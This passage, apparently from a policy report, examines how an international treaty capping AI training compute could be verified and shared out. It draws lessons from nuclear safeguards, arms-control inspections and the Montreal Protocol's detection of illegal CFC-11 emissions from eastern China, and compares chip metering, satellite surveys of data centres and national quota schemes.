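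Monitoring of declared material has a better record. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. Early inspections in North Korea also showed that the country had processed more plutonium than it admitted, which set off years of diplomacy that failed.

The strongest systems have faced few serious tests. Iran is the only country that Baker identifies as pursuing a weapons programme while an Additional Protocol applied. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, after tips from other governments about at least some of the sites. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with an Additional Protocol in force had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

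The one accusation of a serious secret violation under the arms treaties came when the United States said that Russia had tested a missile banned by the 1987 treaty. By then, about five years had passed since Russia began developing the missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for monitoring, but the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the credit belongs to American intelligence. Intelligence agencies also led the IAEA to secret facilities in Syria, North Korea and Iran. An inspectorate for chips would probably depend on intelligence agencies too.

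Baker is optimistic that states could verify an AI treaty, but only if engineers develop secure, affordable ways to check what chips do without exposing secrets. Baker also recommends that states start with a limited verification system that they can expand, since the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones.

### Accounting for computation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based on existing research and 18 expert interviews, describes six largely independent "layers" of verification. Inspectors would use them to confirm that declared work on chips follows the rules and that nobody is doing undeclared work.

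| Layer | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Log what each chip runs | States may not trust the supplier, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Analog sensors | Estimate total computation from measurements such as power use | Analysis needs separate, trusted computers |
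| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies in what staff say | People may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Gather evidence through spies and intercepted communications | Other countries may be unable to check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues say that the last three layers could offer some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical layers until engineers solve several problems. Combining layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Three independent layers that each had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation would together catch it 87.5 per cent of the time. Whistleblowing and interviews are not fully independent, because a government can weaken both by frightening staff into silence.

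The sensor layer resembles a material balance for computation. Inspectors would estimate how much the chips had computed, subtract the declared work and ask about the rest. They would check the declarations by rerunning parts of the work on trusted computers. The sampling formula applies here too, so if 1 per cent of the declared pieces of work were false, rerunning 300 at random would probably expose at least one.

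But this brings back the measurement error that counting chips avoided. At 40 per cent of peak speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP a year. An error of 1 per cent is 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a dozen training runs at the 10²⁴ limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Inspectors may not achieve even that accuracy, since Baker and colleagues list predicting a workload's power use as an unsolved problem. Inspectors would have one advantage over those at a plutonium plant, because a secret training run would occupy particular chips, and taps might show those chips exchanging data for no declared reason.

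The six layers are also meant to detect violations well above the limits some treaties would set. Baker and colleagues consider the use of thousands of chips for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform nearly 10²⁵ FLOP, about nine times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

### Which hardware is ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative. The mechanisms that treaties most need are the least mature. Inspectors could already use cloud companies' billing records and data centres' power meters, but they could not tell from either whether a training run was legal.

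Software can also classify workloads from measurements such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Ansari points out that nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who disguise their work. Even with honest operators, software that wrongly flagged 5 per cent of innocent workloads would raise 500 false alarms per 10,000. A treaty on large training runs would also require inspectors to distinguish permitted from forbidden training, which is harder than distinguishing training from other work.

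Counting operations on the chip itself would be more direct. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and an owner may be able to alter them through the chip's control software. Engineers have proposed two stronger designs. One spreads thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each limiting how much computing the owner could do without a new licence. The other puts a separate processor in a tamper-resistant case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The case is easier to protect than thousands of exposed circuits, but a single successful attack on it would defeat the system.

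Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take leading chip companies between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A programme that began today would therefore take five and a half to eight years, during which chip production may spread to more countries. Ansari also argues that engineers should aim for hardware that shows tampering, as the IAEA's seals do, because they cannot expect to prevent it. But inspectors may discover a broken seal on a chip too late, after the owner has trained a model and copied its weights.

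### Monitoring in the draft agreement

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, monitoring would begin before the technology for it is perfect. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the draft was unfinished, Scher explained that countries would find their existing AI chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones from the factory. Scher estimated that about three factories make the processors for nearly all AI chips. Large data centres are easy to find, because companies advertise them and each H100 chip uses about as much power as a home. Scher was less confident about small data centres, where other countries would have to trust a government's own police to enforce the rules.

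Article VII of the related treaty text on the website If Anyone Builds It provides for an international agency to monitor the chips' use continuously on site. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the agency could rerun the work in its own facility to check. It could also use inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these could not provide enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

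It is much easier to verify that chips are switched off than to check what they compute, so this rule makes the draft more practical than the state of the technology suggests. It also makes the draft much more expensive, because companies would lose the use of their chips even for permitted work if inspectors could not tell it from forbidden training.

The agency could avoid some shutdowns by slowing the connections between groups of chips. When several groups train one model together, they regularly exchange updates to its weights, but groups running finished models need to exchange very little. If each update to a model with a trillion weights is two trillion bytes, sending one over a connection of a billion bits per second would take about 4.4 hours, and sending 10,000 would take about five years.

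Better training methods could defeat this limit. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method that trained small language models with 500 times less communication. If it worked equally well for the model in this example, the groups would need only 20 exchanges, which would take less than four days. Scher listed progress in distributed training as an open question about the approach.

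### Transparency and secrecy

Even accurate monitoring may be unacceptable if it reveals too much. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state needs to see enough of a rival's activity to confirm compliance, but the same information may help it attack. If any access that provides enough assurance also creates too much danger, the two sides will keep arming even though both would save money by stopping.

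One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq after the Gulf War. United Nations inspectors needed access to the security organisations that were hiding evidence of Iraq's weapons, but some of these organisations also protected Saddam Hussein. His government had reason to be suspicious, since American officials acknowledged in 1999 that their intelligence services had used the inspections as cover for spying.

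The United States and the Soviet Union gradually reduced the risk that inspections would reveal secrets. In the talks before the 1972 agreements, the Soviet side refused inspections because it feared espionage, so the two countries relied on satellites and other means of their own. They accepted inspections in 1987, with escorts and checks on the inspectors' equipment. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through soft covers that hid their design. In 1998 the IAEA said it had found no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970.

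Inspectors can count warheads that are under covers, but to check a training run they need information about the calculation itself, which may involve a company's methods or military data. A leak could also do more harm than a glimpse of a warhead, because a thief who copied the model weights would have the finished product.

One proposal would let inspectors learn only whether the operator complied. The operator would first give them a "hash", a short code calculated from its training records. The code would not reveal the records, but changing them would change the code. Later, the operator would load the matching records onto a small group of computers that both sides had checked and secured. Software there would rerun part of the training and report only whether the result matched the declaration.

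Both sides would still have to trust those computers and the devices that collected the data. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied there were any. Such distrust of American hardware makes separate taps and sensors more promising than features built into the chips, because experts from both countries could examine the separate devices before installation.

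Hardware that can also stop computation raises a larger security concern. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global registry of chips and tamper-proof limits on how many FLOP a chip may perform. Such a limit could prevent a violation that an inspection might find only afterwards. But a rival that gained control of the mechanism could shut down a country's data centres. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any such action.

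Some sites would probably remain too sensitive for full inspection. The treaty text on If Anyone Builds It lets the agency adjust its methods according to a site's importance to national security and the likelihood that it is used for AI. That might make the treaty acceptable to governments with large military data centres, but it could also give them somewhere to hide a training run. The nuclear safeguards rules create a similar risk by letting a state withdraw uranium from inspection for naval fuel.

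### Self-reporting under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol avoids most of these disputes by having no international inspectorate. Under Article 7, each government sends the treaty's secretariat annual figures for the controlled gases it produced, imported and exported. It also reports how much it destroyed or used as an ingredient in other chemicals. The treaty calculates consumption as

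consumption = production + imports − exports

The Montreal Protocol calculates a country's consumption of a gas as production plus imports minus exports, weighted by the gas's ozone-depleting potential. Before weighting, a country that produced 1,000 tonnes, imported 200 and exported 700 would have a consumption of 500 tonnes. The formula resembles a nuclear material balance but leaves out opening and closing stocks, so gas in a warehouse counts as consumed. Nobody has to measure what is left at the end of the year, and there is no figure for unaccounted gas to investigate.

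The Montreal Protocol provides some checks on countries' reports. The secretariat can compare one country's exports with another's imports, and governments must license trade in the controlled gases. A committee of ten parties reviews countries that miss their targets or fail to report. The fund that pays for conversion in developing countries also requires independent audits of the reductions it supports. But international officials have no general right to enter a chemical plant and test its figures, and a secret factory with no foreign trade would not appear in those figures. In 2018, air measurements showed that someone was still making CFC-11 after every country had reported stopping.

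Existing rules on AI are closer to Article 7 than to nuclear safeguards. Ansari notes that neither the European Union nor the United States has an independent technical way to verify the training compute that developers report. Relying on developers' reports may be a reasonable start for a law that requires only tests and reports, but under a ban, regulators would have only a developer's own reports to show whether it had broken the rules.

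## Detection from a distance

Scientists discovered the illegal CFC-11 without inspecting a factory. They measured the gas in air samples taken thousands of kilometres away, calculated global emissions, and found more than governments' reports could explain. The producers could not prevent this because the gas spread through the whole atmosphere. A compute treaty would benefit from a similar method, since random checks on declared chips cannot detect undeclared ones.

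### The CFC-11 measurements

Sunlight in the stratosphere slowly destroys CFC-11, so emissions follow from a simple balance:

emissions = amount destroyed + change in the amount in the air

Between 2002 and 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 6 million tonnes of CFC-11. If an average molecule lasts 57.5 years, about 104,000 tonnes broke down each year. The total in the air fell by only about 51,000 tonnes a year, so people must have been releasing around 53,000 tonnes a year. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used a more careful model and got 54,000 tonnes a year.

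Some emissions were expected because old foam and refrigerators were still leaking. But as those sources ran out, the concentration should have fallen 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Instead, it fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year until 2012, and by only 1.0 a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. Montzka and colleagues estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006.

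A slower decline could also mean that winds were carrying less CFC-11 up to where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues therefore looked for other signs of new emissions. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which suggests a new source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, autumn air rich in industrial gases from East Asia became rich in CFC-11 too, but only after 2012. Simulations using real weather confirmed that emissions had risen, though perhaps by only half as much as the simple model implied.

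Montzka and colleagues then considered whether old products could be responsible. The CFC-11 in those products would have had to leak twice as fast as 15 years earlier, which seemed improbable. Demolishing old buildings releases CFC-11 from their insulation, but this should have happened first in rich countries, and American emissions had fallen between 2008 and 2014. They concluded that somebody was probably making new CFC-11.

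### Tracing the gas to eastern China

Mauna Loa is too far from Asia to show which provinces the CFC-11 came from. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park et al., 2019) used measurements from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The stations measure the air many times a day, so they record a low background level when the wind comes off the ocean and a spike when it has passed over a source of emissions.

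A spike shows only that there is a source somewhere upwind. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the scientists explain that they used weather data to simulate how plumes travel, which let them look for the map of emissions that best reproduced the measured spikes.

Rigby and colleagues estimated that eastern China released 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces, and the total made up at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions.

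Emissions then fell quickly after China and other countries stepped up enforcement. The world released about 52,000 tonnes in 2019, 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes less than in 2018. Eastern China's emissions fell to 5,000 ± 1,000 tonnes, slightly below their level before the increase.

Two other gases provided evidence that factories in the region had been making CFC-11 as well as using it. One was carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, and the other was CFC-12, which the same plants can produce. Emissions of both from eastern China were higher than expected after 2013, then fell one to two years before those of CFC-11. That order makes sense if production stopped first and foam makers kept using their stocks of CFC-11.

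Atmospheric measurements show how much gas escapes, which can be much less than factories make. Most of the new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, which releases part of it during manufacture and the rest over decades. Scientists estimated that unreported production averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year between 2013 and 2018, and that by 2020 it had added 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes to the world's banks, the gas still held in foam and other products. The upper estimate for the banks is about eight times the lower one, so the size of the breach remained highly uncertain even after the source had largely stopped.

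### Gaps in the network

Nobody has identified where the rest of the global increase came from. The fall in eastern China accounts for 60 ± 30 per cent of the global fall, so other regions may have contributed. Many of them had no station close enough to show whether they did.

The measurements also could not identify the companies involved. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* says the study could not even determine which industry was responsible. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times had already reported, from investigations on the ground, that Chinese foam manufacturers were buying and using the gas. The atmospheric evidence showed that the problem was far larger than a few rogue workshops.

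Detection was slow. CFC-11 emissions began to rise around 2013, Montzka and colleagues published their findings in May 2018, and the paper tracing the gas to China appeared a year later. The five-year delay did limited harm to an ozone layer that takes decades to recover, but a forbidden training run could be over in a month, long before a similar process detected it.

More monitoring stations would improve geographic coverage. The Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the atmospheric regional monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* says stations should ideally be less than about 1,000 to 2,000 km from the source. A later presentation, the Ozone Secretariat's *Enhancing the regional atmospheric monitoring of substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol* (2026), proposes ten locations to fill the largest gaps, giving priority to southern Asia, South-East Asia, southern Africa,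 the Middle East and South America. By mid-2026, Brazil, South Africa and Vietnam had expressed interest in the idea, and the Protocol's fund for developing countries had agreed to support pilot projects.

These stations need reliable electricity, trained staff, customs officers who will let air samples through, and a country willing to host them. China could not stop South Korea and Japan from measuring the air that reached them, but a large country with no willing neighbours downwind would be harder to monitor without its help.

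A second discrepancy, in emissions of HFC-23, has lasted for years. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce this powerful greenhouse gas, which they are supposed to capture or destroy. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that atmospheric measurements put emissions at about 14,200 tonnes in 2023, while known sources and reported reductions imply only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. The discrepancy was still a concern when governments met in Rwanda in November 2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). Scientists can therefore be confident that the reported figures are wrong without knowing who reported them.

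### Nuclear particles and nuclear tests

Enriching uranium leaves traces too, though inspectors usually have to enter a building to find them. They wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths, called swipes, and send these to laboratories that can measure the isotopes in a single microscopic particle. A particle with a much higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium has been through an enrichment plant. Removing every such particle from a room is very difficult.

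In 2003, swipe samples from Iran contained highly enriched uranium. Iran denied producing it and said the particles had arrived on second-hand centrifuge parts. The IAEA compared the particles with those on parts from Pakistan and concluded in 2005 that this was probably true of most of them. The agency could tell from the particles that the material had been present, but it needed other evidence to establish who had made it.

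Sampling air, water and soil over a large area would be closer to the CFC-11 method. The Additional Protocol provides for this, but only after the IAEA's board approves the procedures, which it has not yet done.

Nuclear tests are much easier to detect from a distance. Baker describes an international network of about 300 stations that monitor for explosions. Some measure vibrations in the ground, others pick up sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air, and the rest sample the air for radioactive material. The vibrations and sound reach different stations at different times, so analysts can calculate where they started. Analysts can usually distinguish an explosion, which pushes outward in every direction, from an earthquake, in which rocks slide past each other.

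North Korea's first test, in 2006, was smaller than one kiloton, but the partly built network detected it. About two weeks later, a station in Canada found traces of radioactive xenon that matched a release from the test site. The network also located North Korea's larger 2009 test, but found no xenon. The ground vibrations left little doubt that an explosion had occurred, though radioactive gas would have been more direct proof that it was nuclear.

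The network was built for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has never entered into force. The treaty needs ratification by 44 named countries, eight of which had not ratified when Baker wrote in 2023. Russia withdrew its ratification later that year. The network can already detect a test, but members can't request an on-site inspection of a suspicious event unless the treaty enters into force.

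### The power and heat of a data centre

Heat is the closest thing a data centre has to an escaping gas. In early 2025, xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had about 200,000 AI chips and needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would need about 150 MW. The table applies the 1.5-kilowatt figure to clusters of different sizes, assuming H100s running at 40 per cent of peak speed.

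| AI chips | Power | American homes using the same power | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | About 1,250 | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | About 12,500 | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | About 125,000 | 7 hours |
| 200,000 | 300 MW | About 250,000 | 3.5 hours |

Supplying 150 MW takes a large substation and high-voltage lines, and most sites of this size also have rows of backup generators. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, which the operator has to remove. Removing it entirely by evaporating water would take more than 5 million litres a day, or about two Olympic swimming pools. Many operators instead use large fans and chillers, which stand on the roof or beside the building.

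A cluster of 1,000 chips is much harder to spot because it needs only a hundredth of the power, about as much as many ordinary factories and office complexes use. But it is still large enough for a run that Scher and colleagues would ban.

Each cluster in the table uses about a gigawatt-hour of energy for that run, slightly less than a one-kiloton nuclear explosion releases. A bomb releases its energy in less than a millionth of a second and shakes the ground for hundreds of kilometres, whereas the smallest cluster releases a similar amount as warm air over four weeks.

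### Finding data centres by satellite

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, runs the best-known public survey of AI data centres. Its analysts compare satellite images taken on different dates to follow construction. They also count and measure the cooling units, estimate how much heat these can remove, and use that figure to estimate the site's power and number of chips. They check the results against building permits and company announcements.

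The survey covered 13 large American sites when Epoch published it in November 2025. Epoch estimated that these held about 15 per cent of the AI compute that chip companies had delivered worldwide, an impressive share for an outside group with no right to enter any of the buildings. Governments have better satellites and can combine the images with intelligence and electricity records. But the survey concentrates on huge projects, many of which their owners had advertised, so it provides little evidence of how easily anyone could find a secret one.

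The chip counts are also rough, because similar-looking cooling units can have different capacities and operators install spare ones. If an estimate of 100,000 chips has a 30 per cent margin of error, the true number could be from 70,000 to 130,000. A finished building may stand partly empty while its owner waits for chips.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. They distinguish between accounting for the use of known data centres and checking that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large number of chips spread across many places. Satellites can help find large hidden sites. At known sites, they can show roughly how much computing an operator could do, which might expose a declaration that was far too low.

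Data centres stay in one place, so analysts can photograph them, but the total is hard to estimate because studying some data centres doesn't account for the ones they haven't found. CFCs are easier to total because they last long enough for winds to carry them around the world, and air from the two hemispheres mixes within about a year. The scientists who confirmed the fall in CFC-11 needed only 13 surface stations to estimate emissions from the entire planet, including from factories that nobody had found.

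Chip production is the closest thing to a world total for compute. If factories shipped 10 million chips and inspectors located only 8 million, the inspectors would know that 2 million were missing. But the 10 million would come from the manufacturers' records, so the comparison would miss any chips the manufacturers left out. The CFC-11 measurements were valuable because they didn't depend on what producers reported.

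### What running chips prove

Once CFC production was illegal, evidence of new CFC-11 was evidence of a breach. Under a complete test ban, any nuclear explosion is also a breach, whatever its purpose. Power use alone doesn't show a breach, because a data centre drawing 150 MW could be forecasting the weather, answering customers' questions or training a permitted model.

A forbidden training run can also be a tiny part of the world's computing. The new CFC-11 emissions raised the global total by about a quarter, whereas a training run that takes one gigawatt-hour would be about one part in 400,000 of the electricity that data centres used worldwide in 2024 (about 415 terawatt-hours, according to the International Energy Agency). The same run would use less than a third of what a data centre with 100,000 chips normally consumes in a day. No plausible improvement in satellites or electricity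 statistics would make such a run stand out from permitted work.

Remote monitoring would be far more useful if a treaty required chips to be idle. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It would require this when inspectors could not verify how the chips were being used. A large site that was supposed to be off but was still producing 150 MW of heat would be breaking that rule, whatever it was computing. Satellites could help confirm a shutdown between inspections, although they might miss a thousand chips running in one corner of a large site.

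Another option is to limit something that satellites can see. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile silos and submarines, which were easy to photograph. They relied on satellites instead of inspectors to count them, and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. But both countries could put several warheads on each missile, and over the following decade their warheads multiplied while the number of silos hardly changed.

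A limit on the power capacity of data centres would be easier to check from space than a limit on FLOP, but it would probably have a similar weakness. Epoch estimates that leading AI chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, a data centre limited to 150 MW could perform more than five times as many FLOP after five years if its owner replaced the chips, and its building and cooling units would look the same in satellite images.

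## Caps, quotas and permits

States that agreed on a world limit for compute, whether in megawatts, chips or FLOP, would still have to divide it among themselves. The Montreal Protocol based each country's limit on what it already used. American and Russian negotiators settled on equal ceilings for nuclear weapons, and the NPT let five states keep such weapons while denying them to everyone else. These methods would give very different results for compute, because the United States has about three-quarters of the world's supply.

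### How the Montreal Protocol shared out CFCs

The Protocol limits production and consumption separately. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country can make CFCs for other countries without using up its own consumption limit. Since 1993, however, countries have not been able to subtract exports to countries outside the treaty, so those exports count as the exporter's own consumption.

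Each limit is a percentage of a baseline. By the mid-1990s the parties had settled on this schedule for the original five CFCs:

| | Industrial countries | Developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1986 | Average of 1995–1997 |
| Freeze at the baseline | July 1989 | July 1999 |
| 50 per cent cut | None: they went straight to 75 per cent | 2005 |
| 75 or 85 per cent cut | 75 per cent in 1994 | 85 per cent in 2007 |
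| Phase-out | 1996 | 2010 |

Developing countries qualified for the later dates if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled substances per person, which was also the highest consumption baseline they could claim. The United States used more than a kilogram of CFCs per person in 1986, so its starting limit per person was about four times the maximum for a developing country. This inequality was temporary because both groups' limits fell to zero. A lasting cap on compute that used the same method would make such inequality permanent.

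The developing countries' baseline years were still in the future when the parties chose them, which rewarded countries that used more CFCs in the meantime. The parties have done something similar with HFCs, for which the baseline for India and nine other countries depends on average consumption from 2024 to 2026.

After a phase-out date, a country can still ask the other parties for an exemption. The test they adopted in 1992 defines a use as essential if it has no feasible alternative and is either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society. Asthma inhalers passed, and some countries went on making CFCs for them until the mid-2010s. A separate exemption for methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, was much larger. In 2005, when industrial countries were supposed to stop using it, the parties allowed the United States more than a third of its 1991 baseline. American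 farmers used the exemption until 2016.

Governments choose how to divide their national limit. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave companies free allowances in proportion to the CFCs they had made or imported in 1986. Companies could trade the allowances. A 1990 law required trading to reduce total production, so the EPA took an extra 1 per cent from the seller's allowances in each trade. As CFCs became scarcer, their price rose, and companies with allowances stood to gain a windfall. Congress took back part of it with a tax that began in 1990 at $1.37 a pound for the main CFCs. The EPA now issues allowances for HFCs in much the same way. The total is 60 per cent of the baseline until 2028 and will fall to 15 per cent in 2036.

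### Two classes of state and equal ceilings

The nuclear regime lets an NPT member without nuclear weapons own as much civilian uranium or plutonium as it likes under safeguards. The treaty also sets no limit on the arsenals of the five states it allows to have weapons.

The main exception on the civilian side was the 2015 agreement with Iran. It limited Iran to 300 kg of low-enriched uranium and, for ten years, to 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium. The negotiators chose these limits to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. A cap on a country's AI chips would resemble the centrifuge limit, because both restrict how fast a country can make the product.

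The 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the Soviets about 2,350 missile launchers and the Americans about 1,700, because the Americans were ahead in bombers and in putting several warheads on one missile. Congress asked that future treaties not set a lower limit for the United States, and later strategic arms treaties had equal ceilings. The last, New START, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers until it expired in February 2026.

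Equal nuclear ceilings were easier to accept because the American and Russian arsenals were already similar. When New START took effect in 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads and Russia 1,537, so Russia was already below the warhead limit. By contrast, the United States has about five times as much compute as China.

### The AI Diffusion Framework

The AI Diffusion Framework, a licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025, is the closest any government has come to national quotas for compute. It put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 allies could buy AI chips without a cap. China, Russia and about twenty other countries under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused. Every other country had a basic quota of about 50,000 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, through 2027.

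A government could double its country's quota by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders, of up to about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards it. Large American cloud companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres abroad outside the quota. In return, they had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country from the middle group.

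The basic quota did not vary with population. Iceland and India were both in the middle group, so Iceland could have had one chip for every eight people and India one for every 29,000. The framework also put several members of the European Union in the middle group and others among the 18 allies, although the EU is a single market.

The Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Framework, two days before most companies had to comply. It said the rules would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Those countries had no part in setting their quotas, and Washington could abandon the system on its own after four months. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a government needs the agreement of the other parties to change a limit.

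The United States now allocates chips to China by licence. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) lists the allocations, using documents that a congressional committee released. By May 2026, officials had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 chips, about a quarter of what American companies had asked to sell. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. None had shipped by 11 May. This method resembles nuclear export licensing more than the Montreal Protocol, because officials decide who may buy chips as well as how many.

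### An allocation example

In September 2026, The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* put the US share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. The article gives no source, but NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order* has almost the same figures and credits the US figure to Epoch AI. In the original data, from May 2025, Epoch AI attributed about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters to the United States and 15 per cent to China.

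Stanford HAI (2026) puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, where each chip is counted as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. The table shows three ways to divide that total, in millions of H100-equivalents, if a treaty froze it at that level. The first uses the 75, 15 and 5 per cent shares, the second splits the combined American and Chinese shares equally between the two countries, and the third allocates compute by population.

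| | Share of world population | Frozen baseline | Equal ceilings for the two leaders | Equal per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4% | 12.8 | 7.7 | 0.7 |
| China | 17% | 2.6 | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| European Union | 5% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Everyone else | 73% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 12.6 |

The frozen baseline is easiest for the United States to accept and hardest for China, because it would make the American lead permanent. The Montreal Protocol gave China, as a developing country, an extra 14 years to phase out CFCs. A similar delay for compute would soon reverse the two countries' positions. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If China's stock grew at that rate while the American stock stayed frozen, China would overtake the United States in about 16 months.

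The effect of an equal ceiling depends on where negotiators set it. At China's present level of 2.6 million, the United States would have to switch off 80 per cent of its compute. At the American level of 12.8 million, the ceiling would not restrict China until its stock had grown fivefold. The halfway figure in the table would require the United States to switch off 40 per cent of its compute and would let China triple its own. But China could not expand that much quickly without foreign chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. An equal ceiling would therefore be of little use to China unless the United States also relaxed its export controls.

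Equal shares per person would hardly change the Chinese or European totals, but would cut the American one by about 94 per cent. Most of that compute would go to countries that now have very little. According to the Indian news site ABP Live, India has 1.6 per cent of the world's compute, or about 270,000 H100-equivalents; an equal share would be about 3 million. India could not fill such a quota soon, so it would probably lease much of it to American companies. At $1,000 a year for each H100-equivalent, the United States would pay other countries about $12 billion a year to lease enough quota to keep all its present compute. That may be a fair price for using more than an equal share, but it's hard to imagine an American government agreeing to it.

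A limit on the size of training runs avoids most of this dispute. Miotti's treaty and Scher and colleagues' draft each apply a single FLOP threshold to every country, so countries don't have to negotiate national shares. The United States would keep most of the world's chips, but it could not use them for a larger run than other countries are allowed.

### Choosing the baseline

The age of the baseline matters far more for compute than it did for CFCs. The Montreal Protocol's first freeze began two and a half years after the end of its baseline year. If a compute treaty left the same gap and the world's stock of compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, the stock would be about 20 times the baseline when the freeze began, and states would have to switch off 95 per cent of it. A more recent baseline would require smaller cuts, but companies would rush to install chips before it was set.

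The choice of baseline year would also change the national shares. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which relays figures from Epoch AI, reports that the United States received 60 to 63 per cent of the world's new AI compute each year from 2022 to 2024. Its share rose to about 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China would therefore want an early baseline year and the United States a late one.

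The two governments would also disagree about what to count. China's share is 15 per cent in the cluster data but only about 10 per cent in Epoch AI's newer estimate, which uses customs and production records to estimate the compute delivered worldwide since 2022. When Epoch AI counted by owner, leaving out smuggled chips, Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent at the end of 2025. With the total in the example, China's quota would be 2.6 million, 1.7 million or 0.9 million H100-equivalents, respectively. Counting chips without regard to speed would help China, because many of its chips are slower than the American ones. China has about 18 per cent of chips by number, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

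Even with an agreed definition, the figures are poor. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster data as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Two independent methods produced that number, but the article describes it as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

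Beijing could settle much of this by declaring its chips, but it would have to decide whether to include the smuggled ones. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. If Beijing left these chips out, its quota would be too small for the compute it already had. If it included them, it would be admitting to the smuggling and asking Washington to reward it with a larger quota.

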